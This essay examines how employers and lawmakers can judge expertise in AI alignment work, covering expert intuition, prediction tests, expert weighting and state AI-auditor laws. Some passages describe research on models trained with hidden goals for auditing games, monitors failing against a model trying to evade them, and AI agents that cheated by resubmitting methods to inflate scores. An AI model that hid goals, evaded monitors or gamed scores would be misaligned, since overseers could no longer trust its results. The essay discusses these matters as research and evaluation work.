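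*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, gives examples that support both sides. One puzzle asks which word goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly find the answer, "sky", but everyone can see that it is right. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but that would make the total $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, which suggests that people may not check an answer even when checking takes only a few seconds.

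A later reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argued that the world would be very strange if checking alignment research were no easier than doing it, because even someone who had completely solved alignment could then not convince most of the people who mattered. Sceptics might answer that in some debates the person who is right really cannot convince others. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* gives the example of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano's 2021 disagreement about how abruptly AI would advance. Observers heard reasonable points from both and could not tell who was right.

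How easy alignment work is to check depends partly on the claim. If a candidate points out a missing assumption in a paper, the author can usually confirm it. If the candidate finds nothing wrong, nobody knows whether the paper is sound or the candidate missed a flaw. Employers can therefore assess people who find flaws more reliably than people who claim to have a flawless solution. The eliciting latent knowledge contest relied on this difference. But someone who is good at finding flaws may not be good at inventing methods.

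### Work that experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, separates research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs from conceptual research, where neither helps much. The distinction is about how people check the work, not how much thought it takes. Relativity was a conceptual achievement, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because astronomers could test its predictions.

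Much alignment work is ordinary science by this standard. Researchers can test whether a monitor catches a model that cheats on programming tasks by training a model to cheat in known ways and counting how often the monitor detects the cheating. It is harder to establish whether the monitor would also catch a far more capable model that was trying to evade it. Tests on stronger models may provide part of the answer, but the rest depends on argument.

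One critic replied that even ordinary experiments depend on conceptual thinking. He had found two measurements of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. He thought one experiment did not measure what the researchers believed it did, because they had made a false assumption. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes thought, but argued that once somebody has suggested it, a further experiment could plausibly show whether they are right.

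Experiments also help a field correct the people who judge its work. According to another reader of Carlsmith's essay, scientists with good judgement often see the answer early, from indirect evidence, and then collect increasingly direct evidence until their colleagues give in. Where direct evidence is unavailable, people with poor judgement keep their reputations, get promoted and hire others like themselves. On this account, the third step of the sceptics' argument applies mainly to conceptual research.

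The history of language models is an example of such a correction. According to one AI researcher, many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing that models improve predictably with size. An employer in 2019 who hired on academic reputation might have missed the people behind both, but later models made the value of their work obvious.

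Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that other sciences have similar problems with evaluation, because companies that want AI to do research will work hard to solve them. But mistakes may matter less in those fields, and the solutions could arrive too late for alignment.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts go wrong, while Klein studied experts who make good decisions under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but reached the same answer about when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman and Klein require two conditions:

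- The environment must be regular enough that the available signs really do indicate what will happen.
- The expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Fire commanders meet both conditions, because a building gives signs before it collapses and a commander soon finds out whether a guess was right. Experts who make long-term political forecasts have plenty of experience, but a large study found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

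Kahneman and Klein cite a review of many professions that found good judgement among physicists, mathematicians and accountants, but poor judgement among personnel selectors and college admissions officers. Kahneman himself had once assessed officer candidates in the Israeli army, using field tests and interviews, and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

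Feedback can also be misleading. One doctor in the early twentieth century often correctly predicted which of his patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. Something similar could happen to a funder who backs a promising student. The grant provides two years of research funding, a mentor and useful contacts. The student publishes a good paper, while the rejected applicants, who had to take other jobs, publish nothing. The funder may see this as proof of good judgement, even if the rejected applicants would have done just as well with the same grant.

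The two conditions suggest that the sceptics are right about some kinds of alignment work and wrong about others.

| What the employer has to judge | Regular environment? | Feedback for the judge | Are the sceptics right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering for experiments | Yes | Hours to weeks | No |
| Experiments on current models | Mostly, though models change quickly | Months, if others repeat the work | Only about what the results mean for much stronger AI |
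| Mathematical theory | Yes, for whether a proof is correct | When others check the proof | Only about whether the theory applies to real AI systems |
| Arguments about AI that doesn't exist yet | Unknown | Years, or never | Largely |
| Who will do important research in future | Weakly | Years, and only for the people who got the chance | Largely |

Someone can be an expert at one kind of task and not at another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who are good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They add that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the expertise ends. An employer should therefore give a lot of weight to an experienced experimenter's opinion of how well a candidate runs experiments, and less to their opinion of whether the candidate's ideas will matter in ten years.

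Simple formulas can help when the signs are weak, because they apply the same rule every time. In a summary of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, formulas predicted better than experts in 63, equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But a formula needs many similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome. A large fellowship could build one to predict which fellows will complete a sound experiment. Nobody could yet build one to predict who will have an important new idea about controlling superintelligent AI, because there is no agreed list of people who have had such an idea.

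Most of the posts that employers struggle to fill are in engineering, experiments, management or operations, where the sceptics' argument is weak or does not apply. The argument is much stronger for the few people who choose research agendas. Their mistakes also do the most damage, because they decide which experiments everyone else runs.

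## Measuring expertise on one topic, with and without a known answer

The sceptics' argument is weakest where an examiner knows the right answer or can find it out later, because an employer can then compare candidates without relying on anybody's taste. Such tests exist for several skills that alignment work needs, although researchers built most of them to study methods or AI models rather than to select candidates.

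### Finding a hidden goal

In an auditing game, examiners train a language model to pursue a secret goal, and auditors try to discover it. The goal might be to recommend one company's products whenever a user asks for advice. The auditors can question the model, search its training data or study its internal activity, depending on the access the examiners give them.

Few people would guess such a goal by luck, so even one success is informative. Suppose 20% of candidates are strong auditors, and 60% of them find the goal in the time allowed, compared with 10% of the others. A candidate who finds it then has a 60% chance of being a strong auditor, compared with 10% for one who fails.

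Someone who can search the training data may find the goal much faster than someone who can only chat with the model, so an employer would have to give every candidate the same access. It would also have to test candidates one at a time, since a team's success doesn't show which member had the idea. Whenever an answer leaked, it would have to train a new model.

The game leaves out a difficult part of real auditing. Players know that there is something to find, but someone auditing a commercial model doesn't know whether there is, and has to decide when to stop looking. Examiners could include some models with no hidden goal and count how often a candidate reports one.

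### Predicting which idea will work

Part of research taste is knowing which of several ideas is worth trying. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results. The task was to predict which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests).

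Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing took part, five on each of five topics, one of which was alignment. They had published an average of 19 papers, and 68% of them had published on the topic they were judging. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of each topic's five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs overall, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues had also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and equipped it to search older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45, or 64.4%.

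The experts did no better than guessing, but with only 45 pairs, their result is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The seven-pair gap between them and the AI system could be due to chance. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs, from several areas of AI, is much better evidence that it can do the task.

Wen and colleagues also counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, which raised the human score to 60%, a figure they call a ceiling. This is no evidence that any of the 25 experts had the skill, because chance alone could produce a higher score. Topics had nine pairs on average, and if five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the most accurate of them would be expected to get about 69% right.

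Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, about as often as conference reviewers agree on which papers to accept. But each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with it 69% of the time. The experts therefore shared some opinions, though not many, and some of those were wrong. For example, they often preferred a mathematically complex idea that had lost.

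An employer who wanted to use this as a test would need many more pairs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing somebody who is right 60% of the time from somebody who is guessing, the employer would need about 190 pairs, or 29 hours of testing at the experts' pace. For somebody who is right 70% of the time, 47 pairs would be enough, or about seven hours. Finding enough pairs should not be hard, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes how to build them in large numbers from public leaderboards. However, candidates would have to take the test under supervision, because a specially trained model may do better than they can.

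The test covers only part of research taste. The examiner supplies the two ideas and the benchmarks, so candidates don't need to come up with ideas or judge whether doing well on the benchmarks matters. Papers also mostly report new methods that worked, while much of a researcher's judgement goes into abandoning methods that don't work.

Wen and colleagues addressed the last problem by testing their system on 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each idea to find out whether it worked. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%), which is encouraging but could still be the result of guessing. A fellowship could cheaply run a similar test on people by asking applicants to predict the results of its current fellows' unfinished experiments, then marking the predictions when the fellowship ends.

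Studies in other fields suggest that experience may not help much with this kind of prediction. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues asked people whether findings about the pandemic would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. After discussing the claims in groups, experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%. These percentages are based on only 29 repeated studies, so the difference is about two claims. Marcoci and colleagues also summarise four earlier studies in which experts bet on such outcomes. The betting markets were right about 73% of 103 findings, so groups can sometimes predict research results quite well.

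### Researchers and AI models on the same problems

Most research consists of trying things and improving them, whereas predicting a result takes minutes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared people with AI agents on problems closer to that work. It covered ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, revealing private information and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each one, a researcher or agent had to devise a training method that reduced the fault in a small model.

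Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. If the untrained model scored 40% and the trained one 70%, the method had closed half of the gap. They combined these results using the geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, even if it closed 90% of the gap on the others. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

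Five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could see one another's results, and they kept proposing new methods. The human participants were 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults.

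The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. This restriction probably mattered a lot. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who saw a zero caused by one benchmark would normally change something and try again.

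The agents also had far more attempts, with roughly 150 scored methods per fault, compared with about four human ideas. If all the methods came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only 1.0. The agents would therefore usually win even if their ideas were no better on average than the researchers'. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result, and that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers. One of the three authors works for Anthropic, and another was in its fellowship programme.

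A second comparison in the study is more useful for hiring. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs by giving the agents one researcher's idea, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This suggests that the ideas added little to what the agents could find alone, though it doesn't show that the ideas were bad, because the agents were free to drop them after a fair try.

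An employer could turn this design into a test by giving every candidate the same agents, computing power and eight hours, and measuring how much better the result was than what the agents achieved alone. This would be closer to the job than proposing a single untested idea. The employer should score candidates on a benchmark they had never seen, as Chen and colleagues did with the agents, so that they couldn't tune their method to the test. Examiners would also have to watch for cheating. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating, and in most of those cases an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

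The main problem with such a test is that AI agents can practise against any score a computer can calculate. An earlier Anthropic study also found that agents outperformed people on a research problem with a measurable result, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents in the newer study cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. Employers may therefore soon stop needing people for the skills that are easiest to test this way.

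Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing which faults to measure and building the benchmarks. Some faults have no benchmark yet because nobody has seen them, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models. This study can't show who would be good at noticing them.

### Reputation as a substitute for answers

When nobody can mark the answers, people usually rely on whoever has the best reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well this works on 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related subjects. In six workshops, the experts rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field. The organisers knew the answers, often from results not yet published.

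The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even though some had only heard a one-minute introduction from each of the others. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the workshops, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to accuracy.

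Their conclusion is slightly too pessimistic, because each workshop was too small to detect a modest relationship. Combining the six gives a correlation of roughly 0.18 between status and accuracy, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.37. That is close to Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate for unstructured interviews. Reputation may be a weak signal rather than a useless one. A calibrated reference could be better, since the referee has watched the candidate work, but this study did not test that.

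*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar test with 76 people who answered questions about managing natural resources. Their age, title and type of employer made no clear difference to their accuracy. There was some evidence that people who had published at least one report or paper were better at judging how uncertain they were.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

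Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for using experts' judgement on questions nobody can answer yet. The examiner mixes in questions from the same field whose answers the examiner knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to experts who do well on those.

Suppose an AI company wants to know how often its monitoring system will miss sabotage by a model it plans to build in two years. It could ask ten researchers to estimate this and to predict the results of ten monitoring experiments that are nearly finished. For every question, each researcher gives a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

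The method scores experts on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures whether the correct answers fall inside an expert's ranges as often as they should. For example, 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten. An expert who was as reliable as claimed would have a 65% chance of missing at least one answer in ten questions, a 7% chance of missing at least three and about a 1 in 110,000 chance of missing at least seven. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't score well by giving ranges that would contain almost any answer.

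An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose researcher A misses once and has an information score of 1, while researcher B misses three times but gives narrower ranges and has an information score of 2. A's product is 0.65 and B's is 0.14, so A gets 82% of the weight if they are the only two experts. This example simplifies Cooke's method, in which experts also give a middle estimate and anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold gets no weight.

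Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies that had used the method. They weighted the experts using 80% of the questions with known answers, then tested the combined judgement on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. It did so because its ranges were much narrower, although its statistical accuracy was somewhat lower. In one study, the weighted combination did worse whichever share of the questions they used to set the weights.

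They also report that the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. The score changes very quickly with the number of misses, so such a large ratio doesn't necessarily mean an enormous difference in ability. In the example above, an expert with one miss scores about 70,000 times as high as an expert with seven. Overconfidence alone could cause that gap, so an expert with a low score may still know the subject well.

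Colson and Cooke could rarely check the experts' answers to the studies' main questions, because the correct answers seldom become known. They found that experts who do well on some checkable questions tend to do well on others. It is uncertain whether this extends to questions about much more capable AI. A researcher who accurately predicts the results of next month's monitoring experiments may still be wrong about a model that understands how the monitor works.

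The method might be more useful for choosing the people who assess candidates. A fellowship could give each reviewer the applications of 30 former fellows, with names removed, and ask them to estimate a range for the rating each fellow later received from their mentor. Reviewers whose ranges were accurate and narrow would have more influence over the next round of admissions. This test would have the same weaknesses as mentors' ratings, including the possible halo effect, and would cover only people the fellowship had admitted. Hanea and Nane point out in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method is fairly demanding, so the test would also take time to set up.

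### Can experts spot an impostor?

Another way to test expertise is to see whether experts can tell a person apart from one of their own. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed this test as an imitation game. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues used it to study people who understand a field through long conversation with its members but have never practised it. The researchers call this understanding interactional expertise, and say that much communication in peer review and on review committees depends on it.

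Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment. In the first game, a physicist asked Collins and a second physicist seven technical questions, and nine other physicists read the answers without names. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

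*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a larger version with eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table shows the average total that each group of markers gave to each group of respondents.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by physicists from other fields |
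|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| Astronomers in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 |

Gravitational-wave physicists clearly separated their colleagues and Collins from everyone else. Social scientists who did not know the subject gave everybody similar marks. The two physicists from other fields did only slightly better, and one of them marked almost at random. Each group had only two to four markers, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern suggests that an employer who asks a distinguished outsider to judge its alignment researchers may get unreliable judgements.

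The game is incomplete as a hiring test, because Collins passed it without being able to do the work. An employer that hires researchers because they talk well about research may hire people who can't do it. This matters less for grantmakers, who mainly need to understand proposals and ask the right questions. Grantmakers could be tested by answering questions alongside working researchers, while other researchers mark the answers without knowing who gave them. Everyone would have to answer live, since otherwise a language model could supply the answers.

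The game also measures whether someone gives the answers that experts currently accept, which may not be the right ones. Collins lost touch with the field in the years before the second game. When asked why a detector might go underground, he gave the explanation that was standard ten years earlier, based on changes in air density, and was convinced that the physicists were wrong. They had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Measurements can eventually show which explanation is correct in physics, but in parts of alignment where nobody can check, an original thinker and someone who is out of date could both fail the game because their answers differ from the accepted ones.

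### Consistency when nobody knows the answer

An employer can test people's judgement without knowing the right answers by having them score the same cases twice. A competent judge should give different scores to cases that differ and similar scores to the same case when it comes up again. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio divides the variation between scores for different cases by the variation between repeated scores for the same case.

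Suppose two researchers each score four project proposals out of ten, and score them again a month later without seeing their earlier marks.

| Proposal | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 7 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| 3 | 8, 7 | 7, 5 |
| 4 | 9, 9 | 4, 6 |

The calculation for rater A has three steps.

1. The averages for the four proposals are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 9, and the overall average is 6. The squared distances from 6 add up to 24.5. Doubling this, because there are two ratings per proposal, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of proposals, gives 16.33.
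2. The two ratings of proposal 1 are each 0.5 away from their average, which adds 0.25 twice. Proposal 3 adds the same amount, and the other two add nothing. The total is 1, and dividing it by the number of proposals gives 0.25.
3. The ratio is 16.33 divided by 0.25, or about 65.

Rater B's averages are 6, 5, 6 and 5, so the variation between proposals is 0.67. The two ratings of each proposal differ by 2 points, so the variation between repeated ratings is 2. The ratio of the first to the second is about 0.33. Random scoring would typically give a ratio of around 1, so there is no sign that rater B can tell these proposals apart.

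With only four proposals, about one random rater in twenty would get a ratio above 6.6 by luck. Even an excellent judge will get a low ratio if the proposals are almost equally good. An employer should therefore use more proposals and compare only people who have rated the same ones. Raters may also remember their earlier marks, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

The more serious flaw is that a rater can be consistent and still be wrong. A rater C who subtracted each of A's scores from 10 would give proposal 1 scores of 8 and 7, and proposal 4 two scores of 1. C's ratio would be the same as A's, about 65, but C would rank the proposals in the opposite order. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and the ratio can't show which. Somebody who scored proposals purely by length would also get a very high ratio.

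The ratio is therefore most useful for finding people who should not be judging. A fellowship could include ten applications twice in a reviewer's pile, with the names changed, and stop using reviewers who can't reproduce their own marks. To assess the remaining reviewers, it would still need outside evidence, such as a few projects whose results are already known.

Comparing a rater's scores with the group's average has a similar weakness. It works well when most people in the group are reasonably competent, because their separate mistakes cancel out. If they share a mistake, the rater who avoids it will look like the worst judge. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than chance would predict, yet their majority vote was wrong about half the time.

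### How far skill on one topic carries over

All these methods test people on one topic, but employers often hire them for another. For example, someone may spend a fellowship on interpretability and then apply to a team that works on supervising AI agents. MATS made an assumption about how well expertise transfers when it marked down research experience from other fields in its composite score, and there is no public evidence that the size of the reduction was right.

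Much of what an interpretability researcher can do should carry over to other topics. They can write code for experiments, run language models on many processors, check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, and explain a result clearly. General mental ability also helps people in most jobs and probably makes it easier to learn a new topic.

Knowledge of the topic itself transfers much less. In Collins's second game, the specialists gave the astronomers 19 points, only two more than they gave the social scientists and eight fewer than they gave the gravitational-wave physicists. The astronomers worked in the same department as the specialists, and one of them had learned about the subject from seminars, committee papers and popular articles. Even so, the group's answers averaged barely above "unconvincing". The game did not test how quickly the astronomers could have caught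 up.

Collins's own experience suggests people can pick up some of this knowledge quickly. He thought a short conversation with a specialist would have corrected most of his technical mistakes. His sense of which scientists to take seriously was harder to recover. In two days of emails about a possible discovery, he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people who wrote. He estimated that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

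His example is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed to have found new evidence for his earlier detections. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel Prize. None of the specialists Collins asked had read it, because Weber had already lost his credibility with them. A newcomer to a topic in alignment faces the same difficulty as that outsider when deciding which of a hundred recent papers to build on. Specialists can be wrong to ignore someone, so knowing whom they take seriously is useful only if the field's opinions are mostly sound.

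The ability to assess other people's work probably carries over to other topics less well than the ability to run experiments. *Expertise in performance assessment*, a study of people who assess medical students, finds that knowledge of the subject is central to judging performance, especially when a problem has several acceptable solutions. The study relies on the assessors' own reports, but its finding is consistent with the poor marking by physicists from other fields and with Kahneman and Klein's requirement that experts learn from feedback on the task in question. A senior interpretability researcher may therefore judge candidates for their own team well but be not much better than a capable outsider at choosing people to work on supervision.

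Different methods can also work better on different topics within alignment. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed to stop models from giving in to users' false beliefs trained the model on its own better answers. Of the methods they proposed for models that seek power, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. These figures partly reflect what the agents had read, but a person who had learned one method thoroughly would have had a bigger advantage on one problem than on the other.

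None of these studies of AI research can measure how much skill carries over between topics. Wen and colleagues tested each expert on a single topic, and nearly all the researchers in Chen and colleagues' study submitted only one idea. A proper test would give the same people problems on two topics and compare their results. Suppose 60 researchers each worked on several interpretability problems and several supervision problems, and their scores on the two topics correlated at 0.3. If each score had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between the underlying skills would be about 0.6 (0.3 divided by 0.5). With only 60 people, the margin of error on that estimate would still run from about 0.1 to 1.

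When a researcher changes teams, employers can more easily get a rough idea of whether skill carries over between topics. The new team could ask the researcher to predict the results of its next ten experiments on arrival and again after six months, and have its existing members make the same predictions. If the newcomer did about as well as the others on arrival, the skill carried over. If they caught up within six months, an employer could hire good researchers from other topics and wait for them to catch up. If they were still far behind, it should look for people who had worked on its own topic.

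## Laws that require auditors and must say who qualifies

An employer can judge candidates however it likes, because it suffers most of the harm from a bad hire. But when a law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, the audit is meant to protect the public, and the company paying for it may prefer an auditor who misses things. Lawmakers therefore have to define competence themselves or decide who will. Illinois and California did this in different ways in 2026.

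### Illinois leaves the choice to the client

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its audit rules apply to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Probably only a handful of companies meet both conditions.

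These companies have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From 2028, each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* quotes the same standard from the signed law. The Senate's version has no register of auditors, no exam and no official approval. The developer chooses the auditor, so it initially decides whether the auditor is competent. The attorney general enforces the law and could presumably challenge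 the choice of a plainly unqualified auditor.

Read literally, the competence rule could favour the wrong firms. Three leading safety researchers who start an audit company have the expertise themselves but may never have employed anybody else who has it. A large accounting firm that once hired a safety consultant has the required experience, even if its own staff know little about AI. A sensible official would probably accept the researchers, but a cautious client might choose the accounting firm to avoid a dispute over whether its auditor qualifies.

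Much of the audit does not require a safety researcher. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold. An auditor can see from the developer's records whether it ran the test before release and acted on the result. Judging whether the test would detect a dangerous model takes far more expertise. The law lets each developer define its own thresholds, so an auditor could find that a developer had complied with a poor framework.

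Auditing is therefore only a small part of AI safety work. It overlaps with alignment work mainly where somebody has to judge whether a test or safeguard does what the company claims. An audit doesn't produce a new training method or explain what goes on inside a model. Audits also create few jobs. If eight developers qualify and each audit takes ten people three months, the law would create a thin market, with at most eight clients and 20 person-years of work a year. By comparison, about a hundred AI posts appear on the 80,000 Hours job board each month.

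The law could eventually provide some evidence about which auditors are good. The auditor's report must list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. If something later goes wrong, the public may be able to see who approved the company's procedures. But if one developer in twenty has a serious incident each year, eight audits a year would be followed by only about two incidents in five years, which is too few to compare auditors.

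### California asks auditors to describe themselves

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

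To register, an auditor gives the state's Government Operations Agency its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words and its standard procedure for audits. It doesn't have to pass a test. The firm must ensure, by its own judgement, that each audit team collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills. The agency may adopt further standards of competence later, and it must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

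An auditor that claims its methods are accurate, reliable or valid must describe the basis for the claim, which comes close to requiring evidence of validity. However, the requirement doesn't apply to an auditor that makes no such claim, and one that does may redact trade secrets.

Licensed accountants can qualify more easily, because the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards require accountants to be competent for the work they accept, but an accountancy licence is no evidence that someone can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. The state's accountancy board would also need to find that expertise to investigate complaints against them.

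The second law, SB 813, goes further by letting the agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", a credential for groups with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications, the methods they plan to use and documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or withdraw the credential, for example when an organisation's competence is in doubt.

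SB 813 makes a public agency responsible for judging skill but leaves it to work out how. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version of the bill would have given the job to a new specialist commission with two levels of standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

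On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order moving the deadline for the criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives two new dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verification organisations should work on site at AI companies.

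Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors, and neither California law requires an audit. Auditors who join California's register list the California laws they audit under, so the register probably doesn't cover audits done for Illinois. If so, a developer in San Francisco could meet its Illinois duty with an auditor that has never registered in California.

### Choosing individuals or inspecting firms

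The European Union instead chooses individual experts. Its AI Act created a scientific panel that advises on enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models and can warn officials about a model that may pose a serious risk across the Union. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects members who have particular expertise in AI, are independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and can work diligently, accurately and objectively.

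This prevents companies from choosing their own assessors, but Article 68 doesn't set a test or specify what counts as proof of expertise. Expertise in AI may also be too broad a requirement. In Collins's imitation game, physicists from other fields were poor at recognising specialists in gravitational waves, and a distinguished expert in computer vision may be similarly poor at judging a safety test for language models. The rule on independence excludes many of the people who know the most capable models best, because they work for the companies that make them.

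The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify organisations against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general rules for certifiers, which must define the competence each audit requires and check that their auditors have it, for example through interviews, exams or observation. A national accreditation body can then inspect the certifier and watch its auditors at work.

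| Scheme | Who undergoes assessment | Who may assess | How competence is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Any independent party with "demonstrated competence" | Left to the client, subject to enforcement |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody has to | Registered auditors | Declared by the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to | Organisations the state designates | Judged by a state agency, with criteria due in 2027 |
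| EU scientific panel | General-purpose AI models, when questions arise | Individuals the Commission selects | Judged by the Commission |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that seek a certificate | Accredited certification bodies | Checked by the certifier, then by an accreditation body |

ISO/IEC 42006 has the most developed system of checks, because outsiders can watch auditors work. But they mostly check whether the auditors examine a management system properly. A company can keep excellent records and assign every risk to a manager, but still release a model that nobody knows how to control.

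### The case for licensing

A licence could set a minimum standard for auditors that clients can't bargain away. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $500,000. Both produce a signed report, and the public can't easily tell which audit was thorough. A company that only wants to satisfy the law will buy the cheaper one, and careful auditors will lose work. This is worse than Akerlof's market for used cars, because car buyers want a good car. A minimum standard could exclude the least competent auditors, though it would not make every audit thorough.

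Courts may also need to know how good an auditor was. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. A weak audit could therefore help a negligent company defend itself. Licensing also lets the state revoke an auditor's licence for bad work, whereas an unlicensed auditor may lose only its reputation.

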